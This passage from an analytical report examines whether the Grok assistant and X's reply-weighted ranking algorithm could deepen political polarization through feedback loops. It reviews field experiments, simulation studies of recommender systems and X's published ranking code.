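An assistant's effect on dislike between the camps probably depends more on what it writes than on whether the platform has one. Changing the whole ranking system did not change dislike on X, Facebook and Instagram, but selecting posts by their hostility did. Grok's ordinary replies should therefore do little direct harm. Adding about 11 polarizing posts a day lowered warmth toward the other camp by 2.5 degrees, but software flagged only 0.09 percent of Grok's replies as toxic, or about one in 1,100.

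A polite reply can still be polarizing. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt colder toward the other party when more of the posts they saw contained biased judgments of politicized facts. Software that looks for insults would miss many such posts. This matters for Grok because people often ask it to check facts. If its verdicts are fair, they could reduce dislike, as the added news did in the six-month experiment.

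An assistant could also have lasting effects by changing which accounts people follow. When Grok searches X and cites a post, a reader may follow the writer and keep seeing that person's posts. No experiment has tested this. If it happens, hiding Grok from people who already use it could show no effect even if Grok had changed their views earlier. A better test would introduce Grok to people who had never used it, as Gauthier and colleagues did with the algorithm.

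None of these experiments measured the full feedback loop, because each changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with many millions. The participants' posts, and the likes and replies that ranking algorithms learn from, were too few to change what everyone else saw. Stray and colleagues therefore say that their design can't estimate the additional effects of changing the feed for all users. They expect those effects to reduce polarization further, citing experiments in which people who had become less polarized also liked and shared less polarizing content. If an assistant made people more hostile, the same mechanism could increase polarization.

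The longest of these experiments also lasted only six months, which may be too short to include even one new major version of Grok. A trial of only the first version can find an effect in the wrong direction, as in the earlier calculation with an exaggerating assistant.

A short trial misses more of the total effect when more of each change comes back in the next round. In the invented example at the start of this report, 4 percent came back. If that continued, all later rounds together would add only about 4 percent to the first effect, and a trial of a few weeks would be nearly as informative as one of several years. If half of each change came back, the final effect would be twice the first. If nine tenths came back, it would be ten times the first, and an effect initially too small for any of these experiments to detect could eventually become substantial.

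## How recommender systems learn from the behaviour they provoke

The field experiments did not cover how people's reactions shape the system's next version. This effect is easiest to study in recommender systems, which choose posts, videos or products for each user and learn from how the user responds.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five types of feedback loop according to what a system's decision changes.

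| Loop | What a recommendation changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People who get poor recommendations leave |
| Individual | What people think or want | A reader's opinion moves toward the posts shown |
| Feature | What the system records about people | A click history reflects what the system offered |
| Outcome | How people respond this time | People click on a post because it is at the top |
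| Model | Which reactions become training data | The system never sees how people would have reacted to posts it left out |

Only the individual loop changes anyone's opinion. The others can make a feed more divisive while everyone's views stay the same.

Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop with 1,000 users and one video, which the system recommended to anyone it expected to be interested. In the individual loop, each user's new interest was a weighted average of their old interest and the recommended content, which counted as 1 if the system showed the video and 0 if it didn't. Users above the midpoint moved toward the top of the scale and the rest toward the bottom. Their interests could therefore leave the original range, unlike opinions in the averaging models described earlier. For example, two users at 0.4 and 0.6 who give the content a tenth of the weight move to 0.36 and 0.64,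 and eventually to 0 and 1. At the start, a difference of 0.2 in their interest produces a difference of 1 in the content, an exaggeration factor of 5.

The result also depends on people losing interest in whatever the system doesn't show them, which Pagan and colleagues assume in a footnote. If not being shown something had no effect on people's interest, the first user would stay at 0.4 and the final gap would be 0.6.

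In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who stayed. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the system at first underestimated one group's interest but corrected the mistake as it recorded more clicks. It could do so because clicks in this simulation accurately reflected interest.

### Drift and sameness

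In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied when a user's interest in an item drifts without limit. In their simulation, interest typically rises by a small step when the user clicks on the item and falls by the same step when the user ignores it. The chance of a click is 50 percent when interest is 0 and 73 percent when it is 1. Someone who starts at 1 clicks more often than not, so their interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. With a step of 0.01, their chance of clicking passes 99 percent after about 500 showings. The interest of someone who starts at −1 drifts just as far in the other direction.

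Jiang and colleagues prove that a user's interest in an item will eventually pass any limit under mild conditions. Interest must always have some chance of rising when it is above a certain threshold, and some chance of falling when it is below. If there is also a steady average push away from the middle, interest never comes back, and the recommender controls only how fast it drifts. In the simulation, drift was fastest when the system had exact information about which items gained interest most quickly, and slowest when it recommended at random. A steady supply of new items can prevent the drift, because no single item has to appear forever. X always has new posts, but an "item" in the model can also be a category, so showing a user many new posts for the same side may have much the same effect as repeating one post.

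The crucial assumption is that clicking strengthens interest and nothing pulls it back. If each showing also moved the first user's interest 1 percent of the way back to its starting value of 1, that interest would stop drifting at about 1.7. Innate opinions exert this kind of pull in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, instead assumed that preferences never change. They simulated 100 users and measured how much the choices of similar users overlapped. If two users each chose 10 items and shared 4, their overlap was 4 out of 16, or 25 percent. When the system was trained only once, overlap briefly rose above what ideal recommendations would produce. When it was retrained every round, overlap kept rising without a matching gain in how well the items suited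 the users. The choices of randomly paired users also became more alike, because the system applies what it learns from one user to others and then treats the resulting choices as evidence of taste. A model trained on such behavior could understate how much people differ.

The finding depends on the choice of measure. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, reproduced the simulation but paired users by their true preferences instead of the system's changing estimate of them. After this change to one line of code among hundreds, two of the recommendation methods made users less alike than ideal recommendations would.

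Winecoff and colleagues also warn against treating such studies as direct contradictions. Jiang and colleagues follow one user over time, while Chaney and colleagues compare users with each other. Both effects could occur together. If members of each camp became more alike and more interested in their own side, the result would be polarization.

### Values and replies on X

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a loop on X. They used a browser extension to collect the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. They then compared the users' values with those expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring and societal security. To label the posts, they used a language model trained on human judgments.

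The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For you" feed. They compared the ranking of these values with each person's own ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
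|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts people reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People in both parties followed accounts whose posts broadly matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts did not match their values. In a replication, the correlation for promoted posts was −0.20 among Democrats and 0.04 among Republicans. This reproduced the difference between the parties but not the mismatch among Republicans.

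Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the pattern. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of the recorded likes, reposts and replies, but code that the company published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the algorithm could learn to show them more such posts.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The data on people's own reactions cover 961 events from 149 people, so if 6.8 percent were replies, there were only about 65 replies. The correlation of −0.07 also means that Democrats' replies had almost no relation to their values, so it doesn't show that Democrats replied mainly to posts they hated. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with, since likes and reposts went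 mostly to posts that fit users' values.

The party difference has another possible explanation. The posts that got the most engagement across X matched Republicans' values better, so an algorithm that promoted popular posts to everyone would serve Democrats worse even if they never replied. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test. Their measure concerns values, so it can't show whether the parties moved apart on any issue.

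### Why training on replies rewards provocation

The proposed mechanism is plausible given how ranking scores are calculated. Suppose a post's score is the chance that a user likes it plus 27 times the chance that they reply. If a user has a 10 percent chance of liking an agreeable post and a 0.5 percent chance of replying, the post scores 0.10 + 0.135 = 0.235. A provocative post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29, so it ranks higher. If the user replies, the system records the reply and predicts more replies to similar posts. This record doesn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones, whereas clicks in the simulation by Pagan and colleagues reflect users' actual preferences.

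An earlier audit of Twitter fits this account. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement-based algorithm chose overall, but did not prefer the political tweets it chose, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the opposing political side.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has confirmed part of the mechanism. Replying to the study by Epstein and colleagues, he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait" (quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). In July 2026, X made predicted replies count 15 times as much on friends' posts, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier had an interest in presenting the problem as solved, so his admission that it had existed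 is more credible than his claim about the fix.

X has since begun to label posts written to attract replies, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the company's latest public code by a user named Mick. X's description of the label says that predicted replies to these posts don't count toward their ranking, but Mick could not confirm that this rule is active. A predicted reply between people who follow each other is still worth 20 points, about 28 times as much as a like.

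### The model that ranks and the model that writes

X published the code behind its current feed on January 20, 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The company's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), describes a system that gathers recent posts from followed accounts and searches the rest of the platform for others that suit the user's history. A transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, then predicts how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions on a post, including liking, replying, reposting and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for blocks, mutes and reports, and adds up the results. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and most fixed rules, so the ranking depends mainly on users' past behavior and the weights the company chooses.

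The ranking model that X calls "Grok-based" takes its architecture from Grok-1, an early language model that xAI released publicly, but it is separate from the Grok that answers questions. According to *Phoenix*, the ranking model's documentation, X trains it continuously on real-time engagement data. In the published version, its inputs are past actions and identifiers for users, posts and authors, rather than the words of the posts. Because the two models are trained separately, a political slant that Grok learns from text would not automatically carry over to the ranking.

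Grok can still influence the feed by labelling posts. Mick reports that a Grok spam check labels some posts as attempts to solicit replies, so a political bias in those labels could change what people see.

The ranking model can also influence Grok, because it helps determine which posts attract replies, and Grok can learn from those replies. A feed that promotes arguments could make opposing camps look further apart in Grok's training data.

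### How an assistant differs from a recommender

A recommender can only show what someone has posted, whereas an assistant can write something more extreme than any post it learned from, or a compromise that nobody had proposed. This raises the risk of amplification but also creates a way to reduce it. In the experiments on people, AI-written paragraphs made their supposed writers seem more extreme, while the Habermas Machine's statements left groups less divided. Selection alone can also exaggerate strongly, by a factor of 5 in the video example.

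Feeds are personal, whereas everyone who opens a thread can read the same reply from Grok. That should lower the risk, because in the opinion models a common answer narrows the gap more than answers that echo each person's views. Private conversations with Grok don't have this advantage, though no experiment appears to have compared public and private answers from the same assistant. The advantage shrinks if the feed shows each camp different threads. Even within a thread, people may see different replies first, since X began in July 2026 to favor replies from people a user follows (Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

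The training signal also differs. X's ranking model predicts how likely a post is to get a reply, while a language model is trained on the text of the reply, including any objection to the original post. Training on text should therefore reward provocation less directly, although a post with 200 angry replies still contributes far more text than one with two calm replies. Training on user ratings brings back much of the risk, because ratings are closer to clicks. Experiments by Roe and colleagues support this distinction: traits grew reliably under continued preference training but rarely under imitation.

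Finally, the ranking model learns continuously, while new versions of an assistant take months. In the linear models, slower updates make the loop take longer to reach its end point but don't change that end point. A delay should still lower the risk in practice, because it gives people time to notice a problem and because much of the persuasion in the chatbot experiments wore off within months. This protection is incomplete, because posts written in the meantime can stay in the training data and live search has no such delay.

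The companies also change their ranking rules while both loops are running. By Mick's count, X changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" response four times between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. A researcher who saw the feed become less hostile over those months could not easily tell whether users' behaviour or X's ranking had changed.
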